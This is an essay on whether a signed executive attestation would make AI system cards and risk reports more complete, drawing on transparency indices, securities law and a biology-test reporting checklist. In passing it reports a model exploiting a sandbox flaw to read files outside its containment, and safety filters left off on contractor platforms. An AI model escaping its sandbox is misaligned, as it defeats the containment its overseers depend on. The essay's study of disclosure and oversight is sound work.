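# Executive attestation of AI safety disclosures: would a signature make system cards more complete?

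## What is a system card, and what would an attestation add?

AI developers publish documents that describe what a model can do, what risks it poses and how they tested it. The longest is usually the system card, which developers release with a major model and which covers test results, known hazards and safeguards. An executive attestation would add a signed statement by a named officer, or by the board of directors, that the document meets a stated standard, such as giving a fair picture and leaving out nothing important. Whether this would make system cards more complete depends a good deal on why they are incomplete now, because a signature can put pressure on someone who is withholding a fact but does much less to uncover facts that nobody has found.

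### From model card to risk report

The practice began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that developers release each trained model with a record of one to two pages, called a model card. The card would state who built the model, which uses were intended or unsuitable, what data the developers used and how well the model worked for different groups of people. One of the paper's two worked examples was a card comparing two versions of a toxic-comment classifier. The earlier version performed poorly on several terms, including "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual".

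The format left a lot to the developer's discretion. Developers who could not describe their training data in detail could give minimal information, and the card was not meant to make them reveal proprietary methods. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", and they doubted that standard formats could soon prevent misleading cards, whether intentional or not. They suggested using other tools alongside the card, such as third-party audits, adversarial testing and user feedback, but did not list a signature among them.

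System cards serve the same purpose but are no longer brief. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. (Fable is the public version of the model, and Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users.) Anthropic reports evaluations in seven areas: the catastrophic risks that its safety policy covers, cyber capabilities, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's welfare, and general capabilities.

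Some of the detail is unflattering, or at least awkward. In one test the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses and evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. It met all five grading criteria for one of ten pathogens, though Anthropic says it doubts whether the test tracks real-world success. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third gave it a zero. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside.

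Still, the developer decides what goes in. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. For models that do not push the frontier, it "may omit some high-effort forms of investigation", such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It reasons that the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. Omitting these trials may well be sensible, but a reader has no way to check.

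A risk report differs from a system card mainly in scope, since it covers the company rather than one model. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its current policy, assessed all the company's models together, including those it runs only internally, along with its security controls and safeguards. The August edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the rules for these reports. It is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules for when a model counts as dangerous and what the developer will then do.

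Twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims. METR found provisions on accountability in all twelve frameworks and capability thresholds in nine. The first companies published theirs voluntarily, starting in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

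### Who stands behind the document

The cover of the September system card lists the two models' names, a date and a web address. The table of contents has no entry for a certification. The introduction uses "we", names an Irish subsidiary as the legal provider of the models in the European Economic Area, and mentions no individual. The February risk report opens the same way.

Anthropic does have a process for approving these risk reports, though, set out in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The two of them decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, then pass their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a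 role in the company's governance. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

How far is this from an attestation? An attestation has four parts, and the approval procedure has some of them.

- **A named signer.** The policy identifies two offices. No officer puts a name to the published report.
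- **A stated standard.** The two executives judge whether the risk assessment is adequate, which is a decision about the company's conduct. An attestation is a claim to outsiders about the document, such as that it is fair and omits no material fact.
- **A duty to inquire first.** Here the procedure comes closest, because Anthropic commits itself to seeking internal feedback on weak methods and gaps in the analysis before approval.
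- **A consequence if the statement is false.** Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" where it confirms a breach of the policy, but it ties no particular consequence to an approval that turns out to be wrong.

The parts depend on one another. Without a duty to inquire, an officer who signs can protect themselves by remaining ignorant. That duty is hard to enforce if nobody has written down what the document must achieve.

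In an independent audit, an outsider examines evidence and gives its own opinion, whereas an officer who signs an attestation vouches for the company's document from inside. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is an example of outside review. METR drew on a version of the February risk report with five passages that the public version lacks, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. This was much more than the public had, but it was still limited to what the company chose to share or what METR thought to ask for. An officer has far wider access but also has a stake in the answer. An officer could support an audit by attesting that the auditor received everything relevant.

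An attestation also differs from a company's ordinary liability for false statements. A developer that lies in a system card may already face claims under general laws on deception or investor fraud. But that liability falls first on the company, and it usually applies to what the company said, since omissions are harder to challenge. It also arises only afterwards, so nobody has to check the facts before the document is published. An attestation is meant to change all of this by making a particular person answerable, in advance, for the whole document.

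### Voluntary, required, attested

Disclosure rules differ in whether the law requires the document and whether a particular person is accountable for it. Under a voluntary, unsigned regime, the developer decides whether to publish and what to include. Under a mandatory, unsigned regime, the law requires the document from the company as a whole. For example, the framework provision of Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the quoted text doesn't mention an officer. Under an attested regime, a responsible officer or the board must also sign the document, as with American company accounts since 2002.

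A single document can fall under more than one of these regimes. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In the September system card, it also refers to a separate compliance framework for its obligations under California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

This makes the effect of a signature easy to misjudge. If attested documents are more complete than voluntary ones, the legal duty to publish might explain the entire difference. A better test would compare documents that the law requires without a signature to documents that it requires with one. A company could also sign voluntarily, but that would amount to an attestation only if the signer faced consequences for a false signature.

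### Three kinds of omission

A company can know a relevant fact and withhold it from a disclosure. Before publishing its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave one of its models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), one criticism in the model's review was that the company had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair and went ahead with publication.

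In that case readers at least know that something is missing, because Anthropic has committed to disclosing the existence of every redaction. They get no such notice when a fact is omitted without a redaction. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) took the August report as moderately good news, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of an unsigned document can do little except decide whether to presume that.

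A signature has its most direct effect on what a company withholds, because the signer either knows the withheld facts or works with people who do. It cannot mean that the company withholds nothing. Anthropic lists legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy as grounds for redaction, and some of these are hard to dispute. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers share details of training only with governments, and share information on risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. An officer could plausibly attest that every redaction rests on a permitted ground and that the remaining text is not misleading without the redacted material.

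A disclosure can omit facts that the company could have found but did not look for. Anthropic uses filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic published its February risk report during that period. It later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its estimate of what the risk had been in February from very low to low. An automated search flagged some of the transcripts, and staff read those that did not come from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

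As far as the published account shows, nobody hid anything in February. An officer who had signed "to my knowledge" would have signed truthfully, and the report would have been just as incomplete. Only the duty to inquire could have made a difference, and perhaps only if it was demanding. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging, so a check of the logs would have found nothing. Somebody would have had to list every route to the models and check which ones the filters covered.

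Other facts can be found in records the company already has. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, discusses the company's account of incidents during its model evaluations. The earliest dated from April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic had the transcripts but hadn't reviewed them, and a signer could demand that kind of review before signing.

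The same problem arises in testing. In an October 2024 review on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. The company thought the risk that it had seriously underrated its models was low. But a score obtained with too little elicitation, even if accurately reported, leaves out the more important number, which is the score the model would get with enough.

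An executive's signature cannot add facts that nobody knew when the system card was written. Kolt and colleagues note that the risks of frontier systems keep changing because the systems' capabilities are often unpredictable. For example, a model might turn out to be dangerous only in combination with software written a year after its release. Penalizing executives for omitting such a risk would punish them for bad luck, and they would probably respond by adding pages of caveats.

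There is no sharp line between a fact nobody looked for and a fact nobody could have known, because the difference depends on how much effort it would take to find the fact. After finding the gap in its filters, Anthropic said that other, similar issues "unknown to us" had become more likely. A search could find most such issues, if they exist. An officer cannot attest that there are none, but could attest to how the company searched and where it stopped.

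### Timing, amount and accuracy

A signature could change whether a system card appears on time, how much it contains, or whether it is accurate. One of these can improve while another gets worse.

Timing is the easiest to observe. Anthropic requires itself to publish a risk report every three to six months, with a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication, and a system card with each model release. But meeting a deadline can reduce quality. In its 2024 review, the company reported finishing a round of evaluations three days late and said the delay had allowed better elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Requiring an officer to inquire before signing might well cause similar delays.

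The amount disclosed is harder to measure, and page counts are a poor guide. Kolt and colleagues offer something closer to a checklist, which includes near misses and the occasions on which a company's internal safety procedures failed or went unused. A 30-page document with those entries could tell a regulator more than 200 pages of benchmark scores. (What would count as complete is a harder matter than any checklist suggests.)

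Accuracy concerns the statements in the document. Small errors are easy to fix. The change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, corrects one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Misleading descriptions are harder to deal with. In 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old wording covered models that could significantly help people seeking to build them, and the new wording covers only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi points out that the system card for that model calls this change a clarification, and objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. Anthropic's own updates page says the new version of the policy "revises" the threshold. Because the card disclosed the change, a rule against omissions would not have applied. An officer who had to vouch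 that the card gave a fair picture might have questioned the word "clarification".

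## What did voluntary safety documents leave out?

Before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect at the start of 2026, American developers published safety documents mostly by choice or because they had promised a government they would. Those documents are the baseline for judging any later rule. Developers wrote much more about what their models could do than about what might go wrong. Some documents came late, and even those published on time often didn't explain why a test result meant that a model was safe. For many of these gaps, outsiders can't tell whether the developer knew the missing fact, so they can't tell whether an executive's signature would have helped.

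### Three years of scores

The longest-running measurement is an annual index of how transparent the developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4 or Claude) are. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced it to track whether developers become more or less transparent over time. The researchers wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators, searched for public information on ten companies, and gave each company one point for every indicator its disclosures satisfied. The average score was 37, and the highest was 54.

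About six months later, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) scored 14 developers on the same indicators, this time using reports the developers submitted instead of information the researchers found themselves. The average score rose to 58, and all eight developers scored in both editions improved. Much of the rise came from facts that developers had not made public before, which covered an average of 16.6 indicators per developer. Several companies, for example, stated for the first time that they used no human labour to create training data. They must have known this already, but they had withheld it only in the weakest sense, since they published it once they were asked.

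The average fell to about 41 across 13 companies in 2025, but this score is not directly comparable with earlier ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made some older ones stricter. For example, developers used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now had to list the capabilities they had specifically trained for in the later stages of development. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14, so the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. The company-written reports scored about twice as high, partly because the companies added unpublished information and probably also because secretive companies are less likely to volunteer a report.

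Still, some of the decline looks real. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven received lower scores in 2025. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while Meta lost about half its score. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72, so high scores were still possible under the new indicators. Some companies also stopped disclosing specific facts. AI21 Labs said that it trained its 2024 model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read), but gave no figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named nobody in 2025. OpenAI knows whose computers it uses, so it clearly withheld this information, although few readers would need it to judge whether a model is safe.

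### More about capabilities than about risks

The overall score is in fact a poor guide to safety disclosure, because many indicators concern other matters, such as data licences and water use. The indicators on testing and safeguards are more useful here. Wan and colleagues counted how many of the 13 companies disclosed each of the following about their flagship models in 2025:

| Disclosure | Companies (of 13) |
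|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| A list of the risks the company considered | 9 |
| A list of the safeguards it trained into the model | 8 |
| Tests of how well those safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

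The four companies that published risk results at release were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. The scores don't show whether the other nine ran any tests. To earn the point, a company had to test for risks before release and publish the results at release, so one that ran no tests gets the same zero as one that ran them but didn't publish. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may stay silent because good capability results help sell a model, whereas risk results might help someone sue. That would explain why a company withholds its results, but it would equally explain why a company never runs the tests, since it would then have no results that could be used against it in court.

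The last row of the table has a similar problem. If a model has seen the test questions during training, it can score well by remembering the answers, and a reader needs to know how often this could have happened. Usually only the developer has the training data and can check it for test questions. Some companies may well have checked and found unfavorable results, or none of them may have checked.

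The imbalance is older than today's system cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 it hosted 74,970 model repositories, of which 32,111 had a model card. Using keywords to detect the standard sections, the study found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, but one on limitations in only 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Coverage was higher for popular models but still below half, with 39% of the top 100 cards covering limitations and 47% covering evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a later review of 100 cards, found that over 90% included evaluation metrics, but more than 80% contained nothing on interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs.

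Most of these cards have little in common with a frontier company's 200-page system card, but the study also included an experiment that offers some evidence about why documents are incomplete. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had almost no documentation, taking about 40 minutes per card on average. Much of the missing text was therefore probably neither secret nor hard to find, and nobody had bothered to write it. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with a control group, which suggests that the developers had not gained much by leaving the cards nearly empty.

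However, a filled-in section can be nearly as uninformative as a blank one. Only 639 of the 32,111 cards had a section on environmental impact, and model-building software appears to have generated 542 of those from a template.

### Promises, and documents that came late

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that it had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The study shares two authors and much of its method with the Transparency Index, so the two are not independent measurements. The commitments were also vague enough that the two scorers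 initially disagreed roughly a quarter of the time.

One of the commitments was to publish reports on new models. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities. OpenAI had the highest overall score but missed the indicators for reporting a model's limitations and appropriate uses.

A low score on the other seven commitments does not show that a company broke its word. As Wang and colleagues point out, the companies had not promised to publish evidence that they were keeping those commitments. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Any of the eleven might have had excellent security and said nothing about it, so an outsider could not tell from the score whether a company's weights were well protected.

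An omission is harder to dispute when the entire system card is missing. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it the company's most capable model so far. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published a card. This appeared to violate Google's White House commitment to report on its most powerful models, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing (attempts to make a model misbehave). Google had also promised public reporting under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023, and again at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

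Google said that it had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming", as it had first told the reporters on 2 April. If the testing took place as described, Google had results on launch day that it withheld from the public, at least for a time. Google did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and readers had no way to find out whether they had.

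The White House commitment also left room for argument about which models it covered. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then at the industry's frontier. Google was advertising that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks, so it could hardly have claimed an exemption. But a company releasing the world's second-best model, or a cheaper version of its own best model, might have done so. For companies that joined in September 2023, the comparison was instead with their own most advanced model. An executive attesting that the company had published every required card would first have to determine which models counted.

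Other companies besides Google had gaps that spring. OpenAI released Deep Research, an AI research tool, weeks before it published the tool's system card. Meta published a safety report for Llama 4, but critics found it short and lacking in detail, according to Nolan and Kahn. For Llama 2, Meta had described which kinds of behaviour it restricted, such as giving unqualified medical advice, but Wan and colleagues found no similar disclosure for Llama 4. They gave xAI's Grok 3 no points on the indicators for risks and for the safeguards built into the model.

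The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with a published safety framework more than doubled during 2025. But without a system card, readers cannot see whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework, or what it found.

### From a test score to a claim of safety

A system card can appear on time and report every score accurately but still leave readers unable to judge its conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe. The problem is worst for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

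For example, OpenAI did not explain how o3's scores on biology tests led it to conclude that its models were close to, but not yet capable of, giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* goes through the four tests that OpenAI reported. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was nearly too easy to be useful. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. Human baselines normally help readers interpret scores, but these made OpenAI's conclusion harder to follow, because a model that equals experts looks like one that could help a novice. OpenAI also did not say which scores would have changed its conclusion.

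There may be a good answer. For example, the tests may have covered only the easy parts of the work. OpenAI may have had such an argument and left it out, or it may have relied on a general impression that nobody had turned into an argument. The published results fit either possibility. An executive who asked to see the argument before signing would quickly learn which was true.

The same post questions Anthropic's claim to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It argues that Anthropic's elicitation seems to have fallen well short on at least one evaluation. Anthropic already has a record of how hard its testers tried, so a rule against omitting known facts would make it publish that record. The rule would not by itself reveal what the model would have scored with better elicitation, because somebody would have to run the test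 again to find out.

Reports on outside testing have gaps too. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most published evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and what access they had to the model. An auditor who could only chat with the public version might easily miss a danger that someone with full access would find. The omission of access details may often be an oversight, but a developer knows what access it gave and could disclose it without further research.

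*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which proposes a reporting checklist for tests of chemical and biological risk, says that many reports give third parties too little information to attest to the quality of the tests. Some of the missing information exists but is not published. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with that checklist, notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with bodies such as national AI safety institutes.

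None of these reviews can count the facts that nobody knew. The closest a company can come to disclosing such facts is to admit uncertainty, and companies made some important admissions of this kind in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models because their testing could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. Since the companies disclosed this uncertainty, it is difficult to see what an honest signer could have added on that point, apart from a description of the tests.

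### The reasons developers give

Trade secrecy is the most common explanation. When Wan and colleagues prepared the 2025 index, Anthropic replied for 27 of the 100 indicators that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did the same for 30. In some cases Google gave more specific reasons. It argued that details of its training data could help someone poison that data, and that the total cost of a model was highly confidential. On computing power, it said that a number that looks harmless alone can, when combined with facts about the model's design, reveal its methods to a competitor or help someone reverse-engineer the model. This argument is reasonable, but an outsider can't check it without seeing the facts Google wants to protect.

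In these cases, at least, the company admits that it has the information. Google also said that some of its models' effects after release were too complex to measure, so it may have no figures for those to withhold. The 2025 index encouraged companies to make this distinction. A company could earn a point by stating that it lacked a piece of information and naming whoever held it, such as the cloud provider that would know how much electricity the training used. Such a statement takes little effort, and it lets readers know that the company lacks the information rather than withholding it.

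IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on how it built its model, including those on data and computing, so disclosure on this scale is possible. But rivals would presumably learn less from the details of IBM's Granite 3 8B, which IBM says cost about $10 million in total, than from those of a frontier model, so frontier developers may have more reason for secrecy. The security argument for secrecy looks weaker in places. Anthropic and Google both cite security when they decline to answer other questions, yet both disclosed enough about how they prevent the theft of their models to satisfy the indicator on that subject. Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at this level poses little or no security risk.

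These reasons mostly concern training data, computing, design and cost, so they do much less to explain why a company would leave out its risk results or the reasoning that connects a score to a conclusion. Some omissions are easier to justify, because a detailed account of a biological test could itself be dangerous, and the White House commitment excused companies from publishing results on dangerous capabilities where that would be irresponsible. But OpenAI could presumably have said what result would have changed its conclusion about o3 without revealing dangerous details or a trade secret.

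Some companies gave more ordinary reasons for declining to take part in the 2025 index. One said its team was too busy to prepare a report, and another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer. A third thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest-scoring companies all do so.

Competition may also have left little time for documentation. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under more pressure to be first than they used to be, and that safety standards were falling. Google gave no reason for the delay to the Gemini card. A company in a hurry might skip a test, or it might run the test and put off writing it up, and the two problems need different remedies. Google said it had finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro before the launch, so under a rule that barred release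 until an executive had signed the card, it would have had to finish writing the card.

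## When is a model's safety documentation complete?

An executive who will sign only a complete system card needs a way to tell when it is complete. Other fields use completeness standards, which are rules about the facts a document must contain. There are at least five kinds, and a card can satisfy one and badly fail another.

### Five standards

The simplest standard for completeness is a list. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which AI developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, commits them to document "at least all the information" in a Model Documentation Form by the time they put a model on the EU market. Anyone with access to the form can look for empty fields. But a list covers only what its writers thought to include, and this one serves the Act's general documentation duties. The code puts risk assessments in a separate Safety and Security Model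 Report, which applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A developer could presumably fill in the whole form without disclosing any results on biological weapons.

In American securities law, Rule 10b-5 forbids companies to lie about a material fact or to tell half-truths, which omit a material fact and so make the "statements made" misleading. *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) showed the limits of this rule. A subsidiary of Macquarie stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of nearly 3%. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% cap on sulphur in ships' fuel, to apply by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. Its shares fell 41% in 2018, when it announced that customers had contracted for less storage.

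A separate rule required companies to disclose known trends that were likely to affect their income materially. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie's breach of that rule was enough to support a fraud claim. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The Court described a pure omission as silence "in circumstances that do not give any particular meaning to that silence" (quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*).

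Macquarie's silence could still have been unlawful. The Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce its own disclosure rules, and another statute creates liability for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. But those rules work only because the required facts are written down. A half-truth rule by itself protects readers only on subjects the company chose to raise. Applied to system cards, it would create more legal risk for a developer that described its monitoring but left out a failure than for one that never mentioned monitoring.

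Fair presentation concerns the overall impression a document gives. The standard is used in SOC 2 reports, in which accountants examine how a service company, such as a cloud provider, protects its customers' data. The company's management asserts that its description of its systems does not omit or distort relevant information. A system card could contain only true sentences and still fail this standard, for example by spending 50 pages on reassuring results and a footnote on the alarming one. Fair presentation is probably closest to what an ordinary reader expects from an honest document, but two honest people can easily disagree about whether a document meets it.

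American nuclear operators must give their regulator information that is complete in all material respects. A material omission violates this duty even if none of the operator's statements are misleading. The duty allows gaps that would not matter, so whether the information is complete depends almost entirely on what "material" means.

Air-pollution permits have the strictest wording of the five. The eCFR's *§ 70.5 Permit applications* requires a responsible official at a factory or power plant to certify that the application is "true, accurate, and complete", based on "information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". The certification isn't limited to material facts. But the regulation narrows what "complete" means by listing what an application must contain, down to the calculations behind the emissions figures. Regulators may exempt insignificant activities, but an applicant may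 not omit information needed to determine whether a legal requirement applies, even if it isn't on the list.

A similar certification for chemical-accident plans, in the eCFR's *§ 68.185 Certification*, begins with the qualifier "to the best of the signer's knowledge" but still requires a reasonable inquiry. EHS Daily Advisor's *What is a compliance certification?* says the air-permit wording seems simple, but raises the question of how much inquiry is reasonable.

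Legislators can also combine standards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, requires executives to certify both that their company's report contains no half-truths and that its accounts are fairly presented.

### What makes a fact material

The usual American definition comes from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a case about a takeover. TSC and National Industries, which already owned 34% of TSC's voting shares, had asked TSC's shareholders to approve the sale of TSC's assets to National. The companies' joint statement reported an investment bank's favourable opinion of the deal but left out unfavourable information from a later letter by the same bank. It also did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board.

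A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this test was too easy to satisfy and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote, even if it would not change the vote.

Because managers control what goes into the document, the Court thought that doubts should favour the people the law protects. But it also worried that if almost any missing fact could create liability, frightened managers might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". System cards already run to hundreds of pages without that threat of liability.

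After defining materiality, the Court sent the case back, because judges can decide materiality without a trial only when an omission is so obviously important that reasonable minds could not differ. Even the omission of the bank's second letter did not meet that test on the evidence available. An officer signing a system card would often have to guess how a court would later see an omission.

Many facts in a safety document concern events that may never happen, such as an attack using the model. *Basic v Levinson* (1988) dealt with a similar problem, whether preliminary merger talks are material when they may come to nothing. The answer depends on weighing the event's "indicated probability" against its "anticipated magnitude", terms the Court quotes from an earlier decision in the passage that Open Textbooks reprints. An unlikely merger can therefore be material if it would transform the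 company.

For catastrophic risks, this reasoning makes some very small probabilities important. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their illustration, a risk is unacceptable if there is at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. For an event that kills exactly 1,000, this limit works out at an average of one death every 10,000 years:

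10⁻⁷ per year × 1,000 deaths = 10⁻⁴ deaths per year

Under a limit like this, a test result that raised the estimated probability from one in a billion to one in a million would be material, although both would be negligible in most business decisions. Nobody can derive such precise probabilities from a biology test, but the calculation shows why "unlikely" is not a good enough reason to leave something out.

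### Whose decision counts

Securities law has the advantage that investors have a definite decision to make, such as whether to buy a share or how to vote. It also measures the magnitude of an event against the company's own activity. A failure that endangers the public might barely affect a developer's revenue, so a system card could satisfy an investor and still omit what a regulator most needs to know.

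A regulator might use a model's safety documentation to decide whether to inspect the developer or require stronger safeguards. Air-permit officials make similar decisions, and the permit rule requires an application to include enough information to evaluate the plant and determine which requirements apply to it. An application counts as complete unless officials find it incomplete within 60 days, but they can still ask for more information after that. Readers of a public system card can't require the developer to provide more, which is a reason to require more from the card from the start.

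Customers need different information about a model. A bank that builds a chatbot will probably care more about how often the model invents answers than about its knowledge of virology. The AI Office's code accordingly divides the Model Documentation Form by audience. Companies that build on a model receive the items meant for them. They can also request any other information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations well, and the developer normally has 14 days to provide it. The AI Office receives items only on request, and only if they are strictly necessary for its work. The public has no right to see any of the form, though the code encourages developers to consider publishing parts of it.

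The public is the hardest reader to define. Someone who might die in an epidemic that a model helped to start may never have used the model or read its system card, so they have no decision to which a missing fact could be material. A law could solve this by choosing a reader who acts on the public's behalf, such as an independent expert who decides whether the developer's conclusion about risk follows from its evidence. That decision is specific enough to test whether an omission is material. This test would not cover everything that customers need, so the law might also have to name customers as readers, which would make the card longer.

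### A checklist for biology and chemistry tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is written for roughly this expert reader. Its first version, from August 2025, has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They cover the relevance of each test, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's scores, comparisons with human performance, and interpretation. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for giving more detail. The information must be in the report itself, so a fact that appears only in the test designer's paper earns no credit.

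Some of the criteria make it hard for a developer to publish only its most favorable results. The developer must choose the most relevant summary statistics, which usually include the average and the maximum score, since a single dangerous answer can matter more than many harmless ones. It must give the results of major variations in testing conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that it tried none. For full credit, it must explain which scores would indicate a dangerous capability and whether it decided this before running the test.

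The checklist includes sample answers that illustrate how much test conditions can affect a score. In one, an invented model averages 47.3% under standard conditions. It reaches 63.7% when it is given additional scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task) and more time and text to work with, and is scored on the best of five attempts.

Published reports fell well short of this in spring 2025, before the checklist existed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question or full details of elicitation, and OpenAI and at least one other company did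 not say which results would have changed their conclusions. For its best-reported test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19.

The scores in Google's Gemini report were accurate, but the report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When the same study added scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison is rough.

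### One system card, six rules

Suppose that a developer gives its new model a biology test under four elicitation settings:

- The model scores 22 with its safeguards switched on.
- It scores 25 with the safeguards off.
- It scores 31 with the safeguards off and a search tool.
- It scores 48 with the safeguards off, several tools and scaffolding.

The developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards at a score of 40. The system card reports only the score of 25 and concludes that the model doesn't need them.

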